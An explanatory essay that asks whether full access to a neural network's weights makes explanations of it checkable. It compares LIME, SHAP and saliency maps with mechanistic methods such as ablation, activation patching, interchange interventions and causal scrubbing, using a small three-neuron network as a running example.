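# Whether complete access to a neural network's weights makes explanations of it checkable

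## Why is access to the weights offered as a reply to critics of post-hoc explanation?

An artificial neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Its designers choose the layout, and a training procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples well enough. Nobody writes down the rules for interpreting an X-ray or continuing a sentence, so anyone who wants to know why the finished network gave a particular output has to work out the reason afterwards. An explanation produced after training by a procedure separate from the model is called a post-hoc explanation.

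Researchers have argued since the late 2010s about whether post-hoc explanations deserve trust. Critics hold that an explanation fitted to a "black box" from outside can look right and still be wrong, and that its user has no way to tell. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to establish which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour and by what steps, answer that they work from inside the network. They have every number in it and can change any of them and watch the effect, so other people can test their claims. The strength of this answer depends on what the access consists of and what counts as a test.

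### The numbers inside a small network

Three neurons are enough to show what "every number" means. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons in the middle, h₁ and h₂, and one output neuron, y. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. The middle neurons also replace any negative total with zero. Suppose training has produced these values:

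h₁ = max(0, 1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)

h₂ = max(0, 1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)

y = 1·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 0

The network has nine parameters: six multipliers and three biases. Researchers commonly call all of them "the weights". Together with the architecture they determine everything the network will ever compute. The values that h₁, h₂ and y take on a particular input are activations, and these change from input to input while the weights stay put:

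| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For these four input pairs, the output is 1 when exactly one input is on. The first middle neuron counts the inputs that are on. The second is active only when both are on, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to a system's weights, activations and gradients (how fast the output changes as some number in the network changes), along with the ability to train it further. Black-box access only lets a user choose inputs and see outputs. Many arrangements lie between the two. One, which the paper calls "de facto" white-box access, lets an auditor run any procedure on the model but not copy its parameters, and is as useful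 as full access for studying mechanisms. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also counts the training procedure and source code as part of white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues classify them separately as "outside-the-box". The latter paper fairly points out, in favor of black-box access, that outputs obtained by querying a system are direct evidence of how it behaves, whatever happens inside.

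### How a model-agnostic explainer works

The best-known post-hoc methods use only black-box access, so that one tool can work on every model. The standard example is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, which explains one prediction at a time.

1. Describe the input in parts that a person can recognise, each either present or absent. For a text these are its words, for an image its patches of similar pixels.
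2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy an importance that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a simple formula to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a handful of parts. The coefficients of that sum are the explanation.

In symbols, with f for the model, g for the simple formula, x for the original input and z for an altered copy (z′ is the same copy written as a list of parts present or absent), the fit minimises

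Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D measures distance, and σ sets how quickly copies count for less as that distance grows. Limiting the number of parts in g keeps the result short enough to read.

The method can find faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to one that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts not used in training. The explanation of one prediction gave high importance to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that was not apparent from its accuracy score.

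On the three-neuron network, the same procedure produces a simple formula that misses part of the network's behaviour. For the prediction y = 0 at the input (1, 1), removing parts of the input gives three altered copies, with outputs 1, 1 and 0. If the original counts with importance 1, the two copies that lack one input with ½ each, and the copy that lacks both with ¼, the best-fitting formula is roughly 0.89 − 0.33x₁ − 0.33x₂. Each input therefore appears to push the output down. This is the right direction close to (1, 1), where removing either input raises the output. It is wrong at (0, 0), where switching an input on raises the output, and where the formula gives 0.89 but the network gives 0. The result also depends on whether the formula includes a constant term, a choice that few users would think about. The formula for g printed by Ribeiro and colleagues has none, and fitting it without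 one to the same samples from the same network changes the sign of each input's coefficient, from −0.33 to +0.2.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the other widely used explainer. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes it as computing how much each feature contributes to the difference between the actual prediction and an average baseline prediction. An input's share is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be added one at a time. A sampling version estimates these averages from queries alone. With (0, 0) as the baseline, x₁ raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second. Its share is therefore zero, as is that of x₂, although the output depends on both. Minus a third, plus a fifth and zero are all correct calculations,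 but each is the answer to a different question about the same prediction, and a user who sees only one of them may not know which question that is.

### Rudin's objection and her alternative

The best-known criticism of post-hoc explanation comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the following year, she wrote that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation therefore departs from the model somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no ground for trusting the explanation or the model.

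Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, conceded that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, and they aimed for faithfulness near one input instead. They also proposed measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies of that input and showing the user the result. This weakens the 90% argument, because anyone with black-box access can estimate how much the formula's outputs differ from the model's. But the user still does not know how well the formula fits inputs that nobody sampled.

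Rudin's other objection is that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs almost perfectly and still rely on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data and that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear approximation could rely on race even if COMPAS does not. She leaves open whether COMPAS uses race, but argues that agreement between outputs could not settle the question and that people should call such approximations "summaries of predictions".

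Her argument is limited by her definition of an explanation as a second model meant to replicate most of the first one's behaviour. A claim about one part of a model need not do that. For example, "The second neuron cancels the output when both inputs are on" contains much less information than the nine parameters, but it is always true of the three-neuron network. An explanation can therefore be incomplete without being false, but someone has to look at the second neuron to know that a partial claim like this one is true.

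Rudin recommends avoiding the problem by building models that people can read from the start, which need no separate explanation. The CORELS algorithm searches for the rule list that minimises the share of misclassified cases plus a penalty for each rule. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced a list that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences, and otherwise predicts none. Rudin reports that these three rules have similar rates of true and false positives to COMPAS, which uses 130-odd factors. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a later statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, she claimed that interpretable models are equally accurate on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, and called LIME and SHAP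 untrustworthy. For images, she pointed to ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of stored examples.

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) doubt that this approach works as well for neural networks as promised. Designers often constrain only part of the network and leave the rest as ordinary opaque layers. For example, a modular network may answer a question through a readable chain of steps such as "find", "filter" and "take the largest", but each step is a black box with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests.

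Inherently interpretable models are barely an option for the systems that now attract most attention. In an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin said that nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, accepts that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for such models. Work on alternatives continues in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which grants that a post-hoc method can succeed in principle. It attributes the difficulty to standard training, which optimises prediction and does nothing to tie the variables of an explanation to the output.

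### A defence on other grounds

Not everyone accepts that an explanation has to match the model's inner workings. Hatherley and colleagues, writing about medicine, concede that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a system does but argue that doctors can still benefit from them. They observe that human experts often give reasons that do not reflect how they reached a judgement, and that colleagues rely on those reasons anyway. They cite an experiment in which radiologists using an AI system and its saliency maps, which highlight influential regions of an image, identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately than the system alone. They also cite a study in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input.

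These benefits are real where they occur, but the evidence is mixed. Hatherley and colleagues also mention a study in which the human-AI team did worse with explanations than without them. The defence also changes the standard from whether an explanation is accurate to whether it is useful. A hospital can measure whether diagnoses improve without learning whether any explanation was true. But someone who wants to know whether a model relies on race, or on the make of an X-ray machine, needs an accurate explanation of the model.

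Users of explanation methods seem poorly equipped to check the explanations they get. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of such methods. Asked what difficulties they had met, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% said they had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it. The sample is small and consists of people who had chosen to use these tools.

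### The reply from access

Proponents of mechanistic interpretability offer it as the remedy. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes LIME and SHAP as useful but focused on the surface, and mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reconstruct the algorithms inside the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes checkability part of the definition, since an explanation counts as mechanistic only if it is falsifiable and traces an unbroken causal chain from input to output.

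The clearest grounds for this confidence appear in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay by Chris Olah, who has spent much of his career studying the internals of image networks. The essay lists the ways in which his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. A neuroscientist gets noisy recordings from a limited number of neurons, for a limited number of stimuli. Olah can record every neuron in a network on millions of images, and he can return to the same neurons, unchanged, if he needs more data. He can also read the strength of every connection directly from the network's weights. Neuroscientists have worked for decades towards a map of which neurons connect to which, and even that map would lack the connection strengths.

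Experiments are easier as well. Researchers can switch a neuron off, force it to a chosen value or rewrite a single connection. Olah mentions one group that removed trees and windows from computer-generated images by switching off particular neurons, and another that blinded a game-playing agent to one type of enemy without impairing its other skills. Researchers can also start from random noise and adjust an image until a chosen neuron responds strongly, which helps to separate what the neuron detects from what tends to appear alongside it. Different laboratories can also study the same network, which they could not do with a living brain. Anyone who downloads InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, can examine the unit that Olah and his collaborators call 4c:447 and check whether it detects cars, as they claim.

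Olah wrote the essay to encourage researchers to use these advantages, and it does not mention Rudin. The philosophers Kästner and Crook connect these advantages to her criticism in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They agree with Rudin that methods like LIME give too little detail to show what a black box is doing, and add that no number of separate LIME outputs would supply it. But they draw the opposite conclusion, that researchers should investigate the black box as biologists investigate an organism. They argue that researchers know the architecture, the training data and the learned weights, and can perform "any conceivable experiment with arbitrary precision" while seeing all its causal consequences. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also describes a level of access and control that biology cannot offer.

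The case of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, shows what examining a network's internals can add. CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the important part of the picture would correctly point to the label but wouldn't explain why the label mattered. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and predicts others like it.

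In a second case, Olah's group traced InceptionV1's curve detection to a circuit (a subset of the network's neurons and connections) with about 50,000 parameters. They then wrote an algorithm with the same structure, set the weights between its artificial neurons by hand, and compared its responses with the original's on the same images. According to Kästner and Crook, the responses were highly similar. This is stronger evidence than a good fit from LIME, because the rebuilt version follows the claimed steps as well as giving similar results. But the responses were not identical, so a weaker form of Rudin's complaint still applies.

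The reply has a gap, because access to the weights removes secrecy but does not by itself make a network comprehensible. In its opening pages, Rudin's paper distinguishes functions that are black boxes because their owners keep them secret from functions that are black boxes because no human could comprehend them. COMPAS is the first kind, and by her account it would be an interpretable model if the company published it. Deep networks are the second kind, and they remain incomprehensible when their weights are published. The small network above understates this difficulty, since it has nine parameters and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Kästner and Crook answer that nobody needs to inspect parameters one by one, because researchers look for patterns that recur. That is a reasonable hope, but it means researchers end up testing a description that they have chosen and that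 the weights do not supply.

Moshkovitz and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability among the post-hoc methods, together with LIME and SHAP. They are right by the ordinary definition, because researchers produce these explanations after training, by procedures separate from the model. They direct their main criticism at methods presented as useful to someone, and exempt from it research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. The criticism would therefore apply to a mechanistic explanation that an auditor or a regulator is supposed to rely on.

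### Four meanings of "checkable"

People who call an explanation checkable may have any of four procedures in mind. The three-neuron network can illustrate them all.

- Re-running a measurement: a second person enters the nine parameters, feeds in (1, 1) and again obtains h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = 0.
- Testing a prediction by intervention: if the second neuron is what cancels the output at (1, 1), then forcing h₂ to zero should raise y from 0 to 2, and it does.
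- Proving a bound: y equals zero when the sum x₁ + x₂ is negative, equals the sum when the sum lies between 0 and 1, and equals 2 minus the sum beyond that, so no pair of inputs whatever can push y above 1.
- Having a second analyst reach the same account: two people study the nine parameters without comparing notes, and both report that the second neuron cancels the output when both inputs are on.

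These depend on weight access to different degrees. Re-running hardly requires it. Anyone who repeats the LIME calculation with the same samples and settings will get −0.33 again, and that figure will still be misleading about (0, 0). White-box access is useful because it lets people re-run calculations on activations too, but a reproducible number can still be misinterpreted.

Access to the weights helps much more with intervention. A black-box user can change only x₁ and x₂, so they cannot test a claim about the second neuron by intervening on it. The benefit is clearest for proof. Three lines of algebra on the weights show that y never exceeds 1, which a black-box user could not establish even after trying a million inputs without finding an exception.

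Unlike the other checks, agreement between analysts compares whole accounts. A second analyst might not mention a neuron that cancels anything, and might instead report that the network computes a single tent-shaped function of the sum, rising to 1 and then falling. This account fits the same weights and gives the same bound. Re-running the network cannot determine whether it is the same explanation as the first.

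## Does access by itself separate mechanistic explanations from saliency maps?

Set out in steps, the argument from access that researchers offer in reply to Rudin runs as follows:

1. Anyone with white-box access to a network can read and change every weight and activation in it.
2. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have white-box access to the networks they explain.
3. If researchers have white-box access to a network, other people with the same access can check the explanations they give of it.
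4. Therefore, other people with the same access can check mechanistic explanations.

Access to a network does not guarantee that an explanation of it can be checked, because checkability is a property of the claim, and a person with access can make any claim they like. A researcher looking at the nine parameters of the three-neuron network could say that the second neuron cancels the output, which can be tested, or that "the network prefers balance", which predicts nothing definite.

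Saliency maps, which mark how much each pixel of an image mattered to a classifier's output, are a good test of this step. Many saliency methods calculate the map from the network's weights, so their users already have the access the argument relies on.

### How a gradient map is made

The simplest saliency method uses the gradient, E(x) = ∂S/∂x, which measures how fast the score S for some class changes as each pixel changes and the others stay fixed. To compute it, the software runs the image through the network, then works backwards from the score, multiplying by the weight on each connection and stopping at any neuron whose activation is zero.

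At the input (1, 1), both middle neurons of the small network are active. A slight increase in x₁ raises y at a rate of 1 through h₁ and lowers it at a rate of 2 through h₂, so the gradient with respect to x₁ is −1. The same holds for x₂.

Two popular variants of this calculation give different results. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it passes back through the middle neurons, which tends to give cleaner pictures. Here it drops the −2 arriving at h₂, leaving only the path through h₁, which gives each input +1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each input is +1 over the first half of the line and −1 over the second, so each input gets 0. The three methods, all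 with complete access to the weights, gave −1, +1 and 0 for the same prediction. LIME and SHAP, which have no such access, also disagreed about the sign.

Guided Backpropagation can also produce the same map for two networks whose outputs and gradients differ widely. If the weight from h₂ to y were −200 instead of −2, the output at (1, 1) would fall from 0 to −198, and the gradient from −1 to −199. The guided map would still show +1 for each input, because the method discards negative values whatever their size.

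### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues looked for this kind of insensitivity in real image classifiers. They reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map.

In its main test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and recalculated the saliency map for the same image. It did this to Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, in 17 stages, starting at the output end and working down. It also scrambled single layers while leaving the rest alone, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing. A companion test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such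 a network can only have memorised its examples, and it did no better than chance on new images. The test compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

They measured how similar two maps were in several ways, including the rank correlation of the pixel values and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch. To see what a low score looks like, they also compared gradient maps with random noise. The average score over 50 images was close to zero on every measure.

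*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested whether saliency maps change when a network's weights are scrambled. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer. The maps from Guided Backpropagation barely changed, and the same was true of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies those maps by GradCAM's. Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In one example, a network was trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Its guided map is almost indistinguishable from the one produced by a copy with random weights, so a doctor who saw only the second map would not know that the network had learned nothing.

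The guided maps also look much like the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that outlines objects without any training or any model. Adebayo and colleagues worked out why outlines can appear in a network with one layer, which slides a 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l), with k and l each running over −1, 0 and 1,

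where the w are the filter's weights and each a is 1 if the unit at that position is active and 0 if it is not. Across an evenly coloured area the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge the pattern of active units changes and the gradient changes with it. The outline therefore comes largely from the image and the layout of the network. Adebayo and colleagues offer only as a possibility that the same thing happens in networks with many layers.

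Methods that used more access to the network were not consistently more sensitive to its weights. Someone with only black-box access can estimate a plain gradient by slightly changing one pixel at a time, although this is slow. Guided Backpropagation cannot be estimated this way because it alters the calculation at neurons inside the network, yet it was less sensitive to the weights than the plain gradient. GradCAM, which needs internal activations, passed the sensitivity test.

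### Disputes over the test

The first dispute began before the full paper appeared, over a workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which reported that networks with random weights gave explanations similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) with their own maps from networks whose weights were progressively scrambled. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), they argued that Integrated Gradients passes the randomization test if the comparison keeps each pixel's sign, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the class, and fails if the comparison ignores it. The full paper reported rank correlations with and without the signs.

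Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had confounded the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so correct maps for a trained network and a random one might both highlight it. They therefore designed tasks in which training should change where a network looks. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed from those of an untrained network.

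This shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to the weights, but the evidence is largely example maps judged by eye. It also does not help the doctor with the X-ray, because even if the same outline is a fair account of both the trained and the random network, it does not show what training added. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but object that this requirement may be too weak to show which of two methods is better.

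Binder and colleagues give further reasons not to rank methods by this test. SSIM contains a factor that depends on how two patches vary together, so a "map" of pure random noise gets close to the best possible score. Scrambling from the output end also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to dominate the layers above. The paper proves a formula for a single neuron with random weights. It implies that if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group with the same number of activations, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Some networks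 also have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the originals.

They also ran a different test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation, which the white-box test had rejected, did substantially better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, reversing the earlier ranking. Anyone with black-box access could run this second test on a finished map. They admit, however, that blurring produces unnatural images and that another way of altering them would give different scores.

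*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two revised versions of the test, one that reduces the effect of noise by sampling and another that avoids the biased similarity measures. The original test is most defensible as a pass-or-fail check on whether scrambling the weights affects the explanation at all, a use that Binder and colleagues allow.

Access to the weights did not make the maps faithful. Every map could be reproduced exactly, including those that would have looked the same for an untrained network. But access did make the randomisation test possible, because the test requires scrambling the network's weights, which can't be done by choosing its inputs. A defender of the argument from access could fairly say that this test is the kind of checking access allows. However, the test evaluates the method, and a particular map from a method that passes may still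 mislead. A bright patch over a dog's eye might mean that blurring the eye would lower the score, that slightly changing its brightness would lower the score, or that some neuron detects eyes. Each of these readings needs a different check, and the user can't tell from the map which check to run.

### Real parts, a chain of steps and a way to fail

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi defend the distinction between mechanistic explanations and other kinds by what the explanations claim. Under their definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a mechanistic explanation must be falsifiable and give an unbroken causal chain, but it must also be about the network itself, not the software around it, such as the procedure that picks words from a language model's output. It must also be "ontic", meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network.

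An explanation can meet one of these conditions and fail another. "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen" gives steps, but the aether does not exist. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps.

A gradient map is about the network, and the slopes it records are real. Read strictly as a list of slopes, it is also falsifiable, because anyone can recalculate the −1. But it fails the definition because it gives no steps between the pixels and the score. The claim that the second neuron cancels the output meets all four conditions, since it specifies a part of the network and its effect on y, and would be false if setting h₂ to zero left y unchanged.

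The argument from access can be repaired by narrowing it. People with white-box access can check an explanation if it says what particular parts of the network do, in enough detail for a measurement or an intervention to contradict it. Each explanation has to meet that condition, even if it comes from a mechanistic interpretability researcher. An explanation that meets it can still be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) warn in *Evaluating Explanations* that an explanation can seem plausible but correspond to nothing inside the model. A checkable explanation can also be true but unhelpful. A list of every activation for one input (h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1, y = 0) is real, causal and easy to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count such a list as a formal proof of the output, but concede that it is usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

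### Matching outputs and matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness over some range of inputs to the extent that the values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations.

Two accounts of the three-neuron network show the difference. In the first, h₁ counts the inputs that are on, h₂ detects when both are on, and y is h₁ minus twice h₂. In the second, h₁ detects only whether at least one input is on, h₂ again detects when both are on, and y is h₁ minus h₂. Both accounts give the correct output for all four combinations of 0 and 1, so a black-box user who tried only those inputs could not choose between them. Someone who can read the activations can, because at (1, 1) the first account predicts that h₁ is 2 and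 the second predicts that it is 1. The activation is 2, which rules out the second account.

The comparison is less clear-cut in larger networks. An explanation has to supply intermediate values to compare, and someone has to decide how closely they must match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this depends on the purpose, since a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than a rough attempt to steer one. They also say that the variables in a good explanation, called features, are generally not single neurons or weights. Researchers have to posit features, as physicists posited subatomic particles, so access to every number in the network does not give them a list of the "real things" that the definition requires.

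The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for deciding whether a pattern of activations represents some property, such as the presence of a car in a picture. The pattern must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. And inserting the pattern must be able to make the network mistake an input without the property for one that has it. Testing the last two criteria requires intervening on the network, which a saliency map alone does not do.

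### Does the network contain an explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe explanatory faithfulness more ambitiously, as a match with the network's "ur-explanation", the ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. In their view, researchers uncover something that is already there. They therefore class mechanistic interpretability as a third kind of interpretability, separate from readable models and post-hoc explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues had classed it as post-hoc explanation.

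This presupposes that the network contains an explanation to be found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi support that assumption by adapting the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. In the original argument, associated with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks' accurate predictions about cases they have never seen would likewise be a miracle if nothing inside the networks corresponded to real structure in the world. They then apply the same reasoning to researchers' explanations. If an explanation predicts the activations well at every layer, and those activations pass Harding's criteria, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

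The argument gives some reason to expect structure in networks that generalise well, but less reason to expect structure behind every behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. The argument is weakest where they conclude that there is only one ur-explanation, because its premises are about success and do not rule out two different explanations that succeed equally well. They also hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts and aims of the person receiving it. The two positions are compatible if one underlying structure allows many descriptions, but then a researcher who has found a good description cannot assume that a colleague will find the same one.

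Whoever checks an explanation must also be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the view that humans can do so "explanatory optimism". They describe it as a conjecture that the field needs, but they offer no argument that it is true. If a network relied on concepts that no human could grasp, as it might, its ur-explanation would exist but be useless to an auditor.

The layer-by-layer comparison does not need an ur-explanation, because anyone with access can read the activations and compare them with the predicted values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an account of how a small network performs modular arithmetic as one that does well by this standard. They say that other mechanistic explanations match less well from layer to layer, and noticeably change the model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation. Without the ur-explanation, however, a good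 match supports only the claim that the explanation fits the activations on the tested inputs to the measured degree of precision.

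## What can intervening on a network confirm?

A neuron can take exactly the values that an explanation predicts and still have no effect on the output if the weights leading out of it are zero or a later neuron cancels its contribution. Comparing predicted and actual activations would not reveal this. To find out whether the output depends on an activation, researchers replace it with another value, run the rest of the network as usual and see what changes. What they learn depends largely on the replacement value.

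### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. That value can be zero, the component's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on another input picked at random, which is called resampling.

At the input (1, 1) of the three-neuron network, h₂ is 1 and y is 0. Setting h₂ to zero raises y to 2. Setting it to ¼, its average over the four input pairs, raises y to 1.5. Resampling it, which means using its value on a randomly chosen pair, raises y to 2 for three of the four pairs and changes nothing for (1, 1) itself.

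All three results show that the output at (1, 1) depends on h₂, but they test different claims. Zeroing removes everything the neuron contributes, including any constant amount that later neurons rely on. Averaging keeps the constant and removes the variation. Resampling keeps the neuron's usual range of values and breaks only their link to the current input. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling on the ground that people who say a component "doesn't matter" for a task usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task. They seldom mean that the network would work just as well without it, which is what zeroing tests.

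Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on a second, deliberately chosen input. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe it with two prompts to a language model. The researcher runs "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, then runs "The capital of Germany is", which produces "Berlin". In a third run, the researcher repeats the Germany prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the France prompt. The researcher then measures how far the answer moves towards "Paris", either as a probability or as a difference in logits, the raw scores the model gives to possible next words. If the answer moves a long way, the component carries something that is enough to change the answer between these two prompts.

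Ablation and patching can therefore give different results for the same component. Ablation tests whether the network needs the component's activation on some input, while patching tests whether copying that activation into a run on another input can change the output. In the three-neuron network, copying h₂ = 1 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0) lowers y from 1 to −1.

### Testing an algorithm

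An explanation usually describes an algorithm with several steps, not just one part that matters. An interchange intervention tests this description by making the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. Researchers first match each variable of the algorithm to some part of the network. They then run both on one input, replace a variable's value and the matching activation with those from a second input, and compare the algorithm's output with the network's. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the general theory, in which a good explanation is a faithful simplification of the network's low-level details.

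The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the outputs agree:

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap]

The sum runs over the pairs of inputs in a dataset D, and the bracket equals 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they don't.

This score separates the two accounts of the small network that gave the same outputs for every combination of 0 and 1. In the first account, h₁ counts the inputs that are on, while in the second it only detects whether any input is on. Copying h₁ from (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0) makes the network output 2, as the first account predicts, whereas the second predicts 1. Across all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, the network's output after copying h₁ matches the first account's prediction every time and the second's only 10 times.

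An account can also score highly while explaining little. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a 2019 language model from OpenAI, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They then scored several accounts of how it did so at each of its 12 layers. The account with a single variable holding the complete sum was perfectly accurate at every layer, but they call it trivial because it describes almost none of the steps. Accounts in which the three numbers were still separate did well up to layer 4. In the middle layers, the best of the partial-sum accounts was the one in which the network has added the first two numbers but not yet the third, but it was right only part of the time. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network represents different quantities for different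 inputs. They also describe a trade-off, in which a more detailed account of the steps has more chances to be wrong.

Researchers also have to come up with the right algorithm to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the network's actual causal structure.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test because it makes every swap that a hypothesis permits at the same time. It works as follows:

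1. Researchers write the hypothesis as a diagram of steps and state which part of the network performs each one.
2. Software picks an input. For each part that the hypothesis calls important, it substitutes the activation from another input on which the corresponding step has the same value.
3. For every other part, it substitutes the activation from any random input.
4. It repeats this from the output back to the input and measures how much of the network's performance survives.

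If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should preserve the network's behavior. The second account of the small network implies that h₁ has the same meaning at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the software may swap its value among all three. At (1, 1) this changes the output from 0 to −1 two times out of three. The first account permits swaps only between (1, 0) and (0, 1), where h₁ is 1 both times, so the output stays the same.

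Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. On a scale where 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels, two partial versions of the hypothesis scored 88% and 84%. The complete version, which specified more of the steps, scored 72%.

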